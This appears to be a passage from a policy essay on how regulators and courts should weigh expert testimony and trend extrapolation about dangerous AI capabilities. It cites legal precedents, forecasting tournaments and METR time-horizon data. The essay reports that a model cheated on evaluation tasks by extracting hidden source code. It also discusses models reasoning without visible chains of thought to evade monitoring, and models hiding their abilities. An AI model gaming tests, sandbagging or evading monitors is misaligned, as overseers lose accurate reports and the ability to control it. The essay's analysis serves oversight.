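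Courts use a weaker version in employment discrimination cases. Once a worker presents enough evidence to suggest discrimination, the employer must give a legitimate reason for its decision, but the worker still has to persuade the court. For AI, this version would suit a regulator whose main problem is a lack of information. The pesticide version would suit the most dangerous capabilities, where the regulator may never get enough information to persuade anyone.

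Under the pesticide version, a regulator might start with a 5% suspicion that a new model can guide a team through making a known pathogen. Suppose the model then completes several of the steps, a result five times as likely if it has the full ability. The suspicion rises to about 21%. That is far too little for a preponderance, but it is a specific, written reason that a court could review, and it goes beyond the "more-than-theoretical" basis that courts accept for ordering a chemical test. The developer now has to respond. It runs the 2,995 trials, and with a 20% chance that the test is blind, the suspicion drops to about 6%. If the law requires 95% confidence that the ability is absent, the developer still falls slightly short. It can then train the model on the task to make a blind test less likely, or show that its filters would stop the model from helping.

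A developer that refused to run the tests would rightly lose. But the regulator must first present real evidence of a danger, because answering it could take a small company months. A reliable trend in the scores of earlier models might be enough, but a general fear of powerful AI would not be.

A developer could never prove that its model lacks an ability nobody can safely test, such as the ability to seize control of a country. The law should instead let the developer present evidence of how well the model is controlled: which systems the model can reach, who is watching it, and whether they could shut it down in time.

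## How much weight should expert testimony carry?

Federal courts let experts give opinions only when their methods look reliable, but agencies can listen to almost anyone. Regulators therefore have to decide for themselves how far to trust AI experts. Experts have usually underestimated how fast models would improve, though they overestimated how much the models of mid-2025 would help beginners in a laboratory. Nobody can check their estimates of the chance of human extinction. A regulator should rely on experts mainly for predictions that can soon be checked, and should be especially wary of very small estimates of risk, because the reasoning behind them may be wrong.

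### The courtroom tests

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit blaming a morning sickness drug for birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to check an expert's method before a jury hears the opinion. A judge can ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, whether its users follow set standards and whether the field accepts it.

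*Daubert* required judges to assess an expert's method and ignore the conclusion. The Supreme Court softened that rule in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), as the law firm Faegre Drinker notes in *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Exclusion of Expert Opinion Based on Unjustified Analogy* (2022). Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed his exposure to chemicals called PCBs at work. His experts relied on four studies of other workers. Two did not suggest a link between PCBs and lung cancer, the third was about a particular mineral oil, and the fourth involved exposure to many possible carcinogens. The Court held that a judge may reject an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data, and that an expert's word alone can't fill that gap.

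Rule 702, the federal rule on expert evidence, now includes a standard of proof. Since December 2023 it has required whoever offers an expert to show that the testimony "more likely than not" rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments* explains that some courts had misapplied the old version, perhaps because the standard was hard to find, as *Daubert* mentioned it only in a footnote.

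The preponderance standard in Rule 702 applies to the expert's method and data. A witness can testify that a model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, as long as the judge thinks the method behind that estimate is probably sound. An expert who predicts hacking scores from earlier scores might meet this standard, since people can check how often such predictions fail. An expert who predicts that a model will be able to seize control of a country would have trouble with almost every *Daubert* factor, and the gap between data and opinion described in *Joiner* would be very large.

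Agencies don't have to apply these tests. The Administrative Procedure Act lets them receive "any oral or documentary evidence" in formal hearings, and when they write rules they can consider whatever people send them. This is reasonable, because judges screen experts largely to protect juries unfamiliar with the subject, while an agency can employ its own specialists. But the choice of forum then affects how much weight an expert's opinion carries. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could rely on a witness a judge would exclude. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the department would have to go to a federal court, where Rule 702 normally applies, although judges often relax the rules of evidence for urgent temporary orders.

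### Experts who won't show their data

Some of the best-informed witnesses on AI are employees of AI companies who can't publish what they know. The closest precedent concerns Michael Biestek, a former construction worker who applied for disability benefits. A vocational expert told the hearing judge that the American economy had 240,000 bench assembly jobs and 120,000 sorting jobs that someone in his condition could do. Her figures came partly from her own surveys. When Biestek's lawyer asked to see them, she refused because they were in confidential client files, and the judge didn't make her produce them.

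In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), six Supreme Court justices upheld the denial of disability benefits to Biestek. He wanted a rule that expert testimony can never be substantial evidence if the expert refuses to share the data behind it. The majority preferred to decide case by case. A refusal will sometimes destroy an expert's credibility, especially if the testimony has other faults, but sometimes a lawyer can test the opinion well enough by cross-examination. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented. He saw no justification for withholding the data and thought a largely conclusory opinion couldn't be substantial evidence (Super 2019, *Court rejects per se rule on cross-examination in Social Security disability cases*).

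Suppose an employee of an AI company tells the Commerce Department that an unreleased model broke into a simulated bank, but won't hand over the logs. After *Biestek*, a court could still uphold a decision that relied on this testimony. But the testimony deserves less weight than the job figures in that case, because Biestek's lawyer could compare those figures with public statistics, while outsiders have nothing to compare with a secret test. An executive's claim that confidential results prove a model safe should get less weight for the same reason.

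Gorsuch's view is better suited to AI, because a regulator with the power to demand documents can read the logs in private, so it doesn't have to choose between publishing them and trusting the witness. The employee's account would be a good reason to order the company to produce the logs. If the regulator banned the model without reading them, it should lose a court challenge to the ban.

### Wrong two times in three

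In 1978 a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer. Before sentencing him to death, it had to find that he would probably commit more violent crimes. The state called two psychiatrists who had never examined him, and they answered hypothetical questions about a man with his history. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that long-term predictions of this kind were wrong about two times in three.

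In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed the testimony anyway. The majority trusted cross-examination to expose its weaknesses, and remarked that nobody had claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time". Justice Harry Blackmun, dissenting, could accept such evidence in a routine lawsuit for money but not when a life was at stake. Texas executed Barefoot in 1984. Perlin (2024), in *Their Futures, So Full of Dread*, calls the ruling the most roundly criticised criminal procedure decision in modern history.

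The critics are right about the death penalty, but a warning that comes true one time in three can still be very useful to a regulator. The $2 billion measure described earlier had a break-even probability of 2%, far below 33%. Blackmun's reasoning supports treating the two cases differently, since his objection to poor predictions rested on the consequences of a mistake.

The value of a psychiatrist's warning that a prisoner will become violent depends on how many similar prisoners do. Suppose such warnings are right a third of the time. If 10% of similar prisoners become violent, a warning raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:2, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. If a third of them become violent, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the warning adds nothing. Grigson's worst fault was therefore claiming certainty, which hid the error rate from jurors who needed it. A regulator should ask every expert for a probability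 and for the results of their earlier predictions.

### How well have AI experts predicted AI?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and biology, and others were superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their predictions on the first 38 questions with known answers. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

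| AI result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The same surge in language models produced all four of these results, so they aren't independent. If they were, multiplying the ratios in the four rows would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, but the true figure is much smaller. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a formula that extended the current trend. Both groups also expected too much progress in clean hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't underestimating technology in general.

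Experts in biology have underestimated how soon AI would reach a capability they considered dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. Most of them thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a test about fixing failed experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median expert had also predicted that reaching this level would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%.

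They overestimated, however, what people would do with the models. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had the AI models of summer 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters expected 27% of the AI group to finish all three tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference small enough to be chance. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%.

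These errors affect different parts of the earlier calculation. The experts underestimated the probability that a model would have the ability, and perhaps overestimated h, the chance that the ability leads to harm. A regulator who corrected only the first error would be too worried. But the trial tested old models, and by July 2026 Anthropic was treating Opus 5 as able to help make known weapons. After the trial, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%.

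The institute has also surveyed a standing panel of experts since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports early results, in which the median expert gives a 60% chance that AI will have helped solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd also cites a separate December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date was even later, about 2054.

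The panel's programming forecasts followed the same pattern. In late 2025, the median expert expected models to reach 33% on a set of very hard coding problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In the spring 2026 round, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. Their median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR credited Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes.

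Those experts still put general AI a long way off. They gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AI can outperform nearly all professionals at nearly all desk work, at a reasonable cost. Their median date for that agreement, if it happens, is 2050. Given how their shorter-term forecasts have turned out, a regulator shouldn't find that date very reassuring.

Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress, and others have been close. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario, in which AI becomes superintelligent around the end of 2027. They found that progress had been about 65% as fast as they had described, a figure later revised to 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines forecasts from 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress. Their median forecasts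 for five benchmarks were mostly close, but they expected models to score 62% on a hacking benchmark, and models reached 82%.

Forecasters gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological and similar risks to "High" in 2025. OpenAI did raise it, but as a precaution and without definitive evidence. The forecast was therefore partly about how cautious OpenAI would be, and a regulator should check for this whenever a forecast depends on a company's own rating.

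The overall record justifies moving most experts' dates for new capabilities earlier, but not believing whoever now has the shortest timeline. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as the following year. People who have just discovered that their predicted dates were too late can easily overcorrect.

### Can anyone estimate the chance of extinction?

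In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that such numbers are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters of AI risk, they say, lack both past data and a well-tested theory like the physics astronomers use to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike. They have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can show that they are good at judging such rare events.

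Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). If the true chance of some disaster is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, this tenfold exaggeration worsens the forecaster's score by an average of (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 points per question, on a scale from 0 to 1. Detecting the exaggeration from scores would take an enormous number of questions.

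Regulators can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number, because if they do nothing, they are acting as if the risk were below the break-even point. This doesn't make anyone's estimate more reliable. It better supports the approach described earlier, of asking only whether the risk is above or below the break-even point.

The tournament undermines the suggestion that regulators can trust whoever has predicted other things well, because accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with views about extinction. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side moved much, although they had four months and good incentives to persuade each other. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), who advocate forecasting, had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments suit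 this subject badly because feedback arrives so slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about extinction percentages, which also don't show which model is dangerous. A total risk of 3% spread over 300 frontier models averages only 0.01% each. But their argument doesn't apply to everything experts predict. The virology forecast was wrong, and this was clear within months. A regulator can ask for many forecasts that can be checked that quickly and learn which experts to trust on them, without asking for extinction estimates.

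### Who gains if the expert is believed?

AI experts on every side have a personal stake in the debate. Company staff often own shares, which may rise if people think a model is powerful and fall if a regulator decides it is too dangerous to sell. Researchers at safety charities depend on donors who fear a catastrophe. Some prominent sceptics have built careers on calling AI overhyped and would be embarrassed to change their minds.

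The weight of an expert's testimony depends on how much more likely the expert would be to give it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose an executive whose company benefits from sounding powerful would warn about a model 90% of the time if it were dangerous and 60% of the time if it weren't. The warning has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so it raises a 5% probability of danger to about 7%. An engineer who risks their job by speaking up might warn 50% of the time if the model were dangerous and 5% if it weren't. That likelihood ratio of 10 raises the same 5% to about 34%. The engineer's warning is stronger evidence, even though the engineer is less likely to speak. Courts use similar reasoning when they admit some second-hand statements because the speaker had so much to lose by making them.

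A witness with a stake can still be right. Todd found that company leaders' forecasts were only a little too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Many of the forecasters Epoch AI studied expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, but companies were less reluctant than they expected. A regulator that ignored everyone with a stake would lose most of the people who understand the models. It should require these witnesses to disclose their shares and funding, and then weigh their testimony.

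### Getting better answers out of experts

How a regulator questions experts affects the quality of their answers. In structured elicitation, each expert first gives a private estimate with reasons. The experts then read one another's reasons and revise their estimates, and the organiser combines the final numbers. Keeping the first estimates private prevents a famous professor from determining everyone else's answer. Combining the estimates also helps; in the 2022 tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters.

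The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a stricter method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The method suits AI unusually well because new models come out every few weeks. A regulator could ask its experts to predict the next model's scores, check the predictions a month later, and use the results to decide whose opinion to rely on about dangers that are harder to measure. The tournament's results for extinction suggest that this wouldn't work for very distant risks, but it might work for risks from the next model or two.

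Estimates are also easier to check when experts break a large question into smaller ones. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by GovAI, considers what would happen if AI let an extra 10% of science graduates make a pathogen as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which would mean 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. The figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Anyone who finds that too high can recalculate with a lower number, which they couldn't do if given only the 1% estimate.

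Experts can also estimate how much a precaution would help. In the 2025 biological study, the median expert put the yearly epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza. With stronger safeguards against model misuse and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. By that estimate, the measures would avert about two-thirds of the loss, so e in the break-even formula is roughly 0.68.

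Agreement among experts can be misleading. The forecasters in the Active Site study agreed much more closely the second time, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, and people often move towards the group whether or not it is right. The wording of a question can also make the answers misleading, so a regulator that cites a survey should quote the question. The panel once asked its experts to predict what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios for AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute initially reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. It corrected the report after a reader complained, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

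### The collider and the chance of being wrong

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the planets and stars they hit.

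The courts in *Sancho v. Department of Energy* never decided who was right. The trial judge dismissed the case because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the collider's cost, too little to make it a "major federal action" requiring an environmental review. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, calling the plaintiffs' fear speculative and noting that the American government didn't control the collider. A private citizen who sued over an unobserved AI capability would probably lose in the same way. A regulator with statutory power to act wouldn't have that problem.

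*The Black Hole Case* (2009), by the law professor Eric Johnson, considers what a judge should have done if the lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider had gone ahead. A judge could not have followed the physics or found a neutral expert to explain it, because almost everyone who understood it had a career that depended on the collider. Johnson suggests that judges instead examine how the experts reached their conclusion, by asking how settled the theory is, whether the work has contained mistakes, and what pressure the scientists were under. He found it troubling that the safety argument kept changing. Physicists first said that the collider couldn't make black holes, then that any black holes would evaporate, and later that even stable ones would be harmless. Regulators could ask AI companies the same questions, and should be concerned if a company changes its safety argument every time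 someone refutes it.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg put this worry into a formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the experts' argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose experts calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds a one-in-a-million risk, which is a thousand times the experts' figure. Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing.

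The formula's weak point is that somebody has to guess the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. That chance was surely tiny for the collider, since a bad argument for safety doesn't make a machine dangerous. It could be much larger for a model that already completes several steps of a dangerous task.

Suppose a developer's safety case puts the risk from such a model at 1 in 100,000, the strictest of the illustrative limits in *Affirmative safety*. A regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk is then

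0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000, fifty times the limit. Doubt does much less to a high estimate. If an alarmed expert says 30%, and the regulator thinks there is an even chance that the expert's argument is worthless and would otherwise put the risk at 0.1%, the answer is still about 15%.

Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the 5% chance that the developer's argument is flawed, so the developer can't fix this by recalculating its 1 in 100,000 more carefully. It could offer a second, independent argument, such as that its monitoring would stop the model even if the tests had missed something. If each argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 0.25% of the time, and the risk falls to about 1 in 29,000. But if both arguments assume that the model isn't hiding its abilities, they could both be wrong for the same reason, and the risk could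 still be close to 1 in 2,000.

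## How much weight should extrapolation from existing models carry?

Extrapolation works best close to the data. Developers can predict very accurately how well a larger model will learn from its training text, and fairly well how it will score on many tests. They are much worse at predicting what people will manage to do with it. The best-known trend in AI progress got the direction right but underestimated the speed, and its creators now struggle to measure the strongest models. A regulator can reasonably rely on a forecast about the next model or two if existing models already have part of the ability. Courts have accepted projections much further ahead, but those rested on a well-understood mechanism.

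### From training loss to harm

A forecaster extrapolating from today's models to a future danger has to predict how well the next model will learn from its training data, how that will change its test scores, what people will be able to do with it, and how much harm will follow.

Predictions about learning are by far the most reliable. A language model trains by guessing the next piece of text, and its loss measures how bad the guesses are. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly with the computation used in training:

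loss ∝ computation^(−0.05)

Under the scaling law for language models, ten times the computation cuts the loss, a measure of prediction error, by about 11%. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Even so, the law had led developers to build models too large for the amount of training text, as researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022. Their 70-billion-parameter model beat one four times its size that had used the same computation. The law also covers only a model's initial training. Much recent progress has come from later training on tasks with checkable answers, where the scaling laws are newer and less tested.

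Nobody can tell from an 11% lower loss whether a model will be able to hack into a bank. Developers try to predict such abilities by plotting smaller models' test scores against their loss. Meta did this in 2024 for its largest Llama 3 model. It extrapolated over a ten-thousandfold range of computation and only slightly underestimated the model's score on a set of school science questions.

Real-world ability is harder to predict, because test tasks are tidier than real ones and can usually be checked automatically. Harm is even harder to predict, because it depends on who gets the model, what they want and how good the defences are. The earlier formula, C/(ehL), includes these factors in h, the chance that an ability leads to disaster, and nobody can estimate h by fitting a curve to models' scores.

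### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, listed dozens of abilities found only in larger models, such as adding three-digit numbers. They argued that nobody could have predicted these "emergent" abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. If so, a regulator might get no warning before a dangerous ability appeared.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose an answer has ten parts and earns a point only if all ten are right. If a model's accuracy on each part rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of earning the point rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

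Schaeffer's team was right about the arithmetic, but regulators often care about the all-or-nothing score, because an exploit that almost works is no use to a hacker. Later researchers therefore tried to predict the jump itself, with mixed results. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues studied about 100 public models and found that many apparent jumps follow a smooth S-shaped curve that can be predicted from weaker models' scores. The same year Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models directly on a task, which makes the ability appear early. They could then predict whether it would appear in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computation. Leading developers were increasing their training computation by about that much every year, so the method gives roughly a year's notice. But in 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed published results and found that test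 scores followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases.

A score near zero is poor evidence that an ability is far off. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects, such as designing a building or making a small video game, and had people judge whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%, so leading models released a few months apart can differ by a factor of two.

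Mazeika and colleagues also had people compare the agents' work directly, which gave an earlier warning than the headline number. Newer agents were steadily better than older ones, even though almost everything they produced was unacceptable. A regulator monitoring a dangerous ability should ask for similar measures of partial progress before concluding that the ability isn't improving.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

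The most influential extrapolation in AI comes from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then gave the tasks to AI models. For each model they fitted a curve for the chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person t minutes:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's "time horizon", 2^(α/β), is the task length at which p is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model can work alone, as people often assume. Models usually finish these tasks much faster than people do.

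Kwa and colleagues calculated each horizon without using dates. They then plotted the horizons against release dates and found that the horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. If the trend continued and applied to real software work, AI could automate many month-long tasks within five years.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The long-run doubling time stayed the same, but recent progress looked faster.

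| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The forecast depends heavily on which row of the table the forecaster chooses. Going from a 16-hour horizon to 167 hours, a working month, takes about 3.4 doublings, or 22 months at the slowest rate and 10 months at the fastest.

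Horizons for individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR's original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In a METR (2026) note on the method's limits, one of its main authors admitted to having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The data are weakest for the longest tasks, since METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates are consistently off, part of the recent acceleration could be an error in measurement.

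Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons can also reflect different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

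### How well did the trend predict later models?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. At one doubling every seven months, the best model in late November should have had a horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which METR called on-trend. Opus 4.5 followed within days and scored twice the prediction, though its error range was wide enough to include the predicted value.

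After that, capabilities grew faster than the trend predicted. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a METR researcher's median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, which already allowed for some acceleration. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and by early March the researcher considered the forecast too low.

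Then METR ran out of hard enough tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts. A model that cheats this way hasn't done the task, but it has shown some of the hacking ability that would worry a regulator.

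A forecast of a different ability failed more clearly. Researchers used data up to April 2026 to predict how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning, an ability that makes them harder to monitor. Their median forecast was that this time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028. By September, GPT-6 Astra's was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. Even the low end of the wider range, 8 minutes, was above the 2028 forecast.

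### Tests and real work

The trend looks much less impressive outside tidy software tasks. In its January note, METR estimated that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model must use a computer by looking at the screen. If horizons double every seven months, performance on these tasks lags by three to four years.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from METR's data greatly overstate what AI can do at work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. By one such extrapolation, the best models of September 2026 could handle tasks of almost 27 hours, whereas OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. METR didn't measure the 27-hour figure; Naam reconstructed it from another index of AI ability. Critics also replied that some of the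 tasks people give AI inside a company may be impossible, and that Anthropic, which publishes less of this data, may be further ahead. These objections could explain part of the more than hundredfold gap, but probably not all of it.

The figure a regulator should use depends on the danger. A company that wants AI to replace its researchers needs a model that nearly always succeeds, so Naam's 12 minutes is the better guide. Someone attacking thousands of computers can use a model that usually fails, provided that failed attempts use few resources and don't give the attacker away. For automated hacking, even the 50% success rate used for METR's horizon may be too strict a requirement. The difference between success rates can amount to more than a year of progress. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates from METR's original trend that models can do a task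 80% of the time 14 months after they can do it half the time.

In its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed no tests that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. So judgement seems to be improving too, but nobody has enough data to draw a trend line for it.

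Strong models also fall short at ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Did anyone see Mythos Preview coming?

Claude Mythos Preview's discovery of thousands of serious software flaws in 2026 is a good test of forecasting because it demonstrated an ability that had previously only been feared. Some people had anticipated it in broad terms. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model might reach its "High" level for hacking, which includes developing working attacks on well-defended systems through unknown flaws. It cited its models' success rate in hacking exercises, which had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. In February 2026, two months before Mythos Preview, Anthropic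 reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software.

A regulator who had read both announcements could have concluded, by a preponderance of the evidence, that a model would soon find large numbers of serious flaws. Neither company had predicted the month or the scale. Forecasters had underestimated progress here too, as their predictions for the 2025 hacking benchmark showed.

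Hacking ability was unusually easy to forecast, for reasons that don't apply to designing a new pathogen. Evaluators can test hacking safely thousands of times, and a computer can check whether an attack worked. Developers can train models on those same checks, which gives a reason to expect the trend to continue.

### The novices in the laboratory

In biology, high test scores were a poor guide to how much models would help people. By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on tests of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the trial described earlier, which tested whether such models could help beginners do the physical work. Previous hands-on studies had been short or had involved ten people or fewer.

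The researchers randomly assigned the 153 novices to work with or without AI. They fixed their analysis plan before learning who was in which group, and independent judges decided who had succeeded, so wishful analysis is unlikely to explain the result.

Only nine people finished the main sequence of tasks, four with AI and five without. About 14 of the 77 people in the AI group would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling those tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

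The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks. It can't show what later models do, or how much any model helps a trained biologist. Trials like this will always lag behind the newest models, because they take months and developers release new models in the meantime. A regulator can still use them to estimate how far test scores overstate practical help, and look for signs that newer models have narrowed the gap.

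### Rats, doses and sea ice

Agencies have extrapolated beyond their data for decades. The EPA often has to judge whether a chemical causes cancer in people using only studies of rats given very high doses, so it extrapolates from rats to people and from high doses to low ones. Under its 2005 guidelines, it typically starts with a cautious estimate of the dose that gives an extra 10% of animals cancer, and draws a straight line from there down to zero. If that dose is 50 milligrams a day, then 0.05 milligrams a day implies an extra risk of 0.01%. The EPA can abandon the straight line if scientists know enough about how the chemical causes cancer to show that small doses are harmless.

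Understanding what caused a result can overturn an extrapolation from it. Saccharin gave rats bladder cancer, and American products containing it carried a warning for more than twenty years. Researchers then found that the tumours depended on features of rat urine that people don't share. In 2000 the D.C. Circuit threw out the EPA's goal of zero chloroform in drinking water, because the agency had still assumed that risk falls in a straight line to zero dose after its own scientists concluded that there was probably a safe dose.

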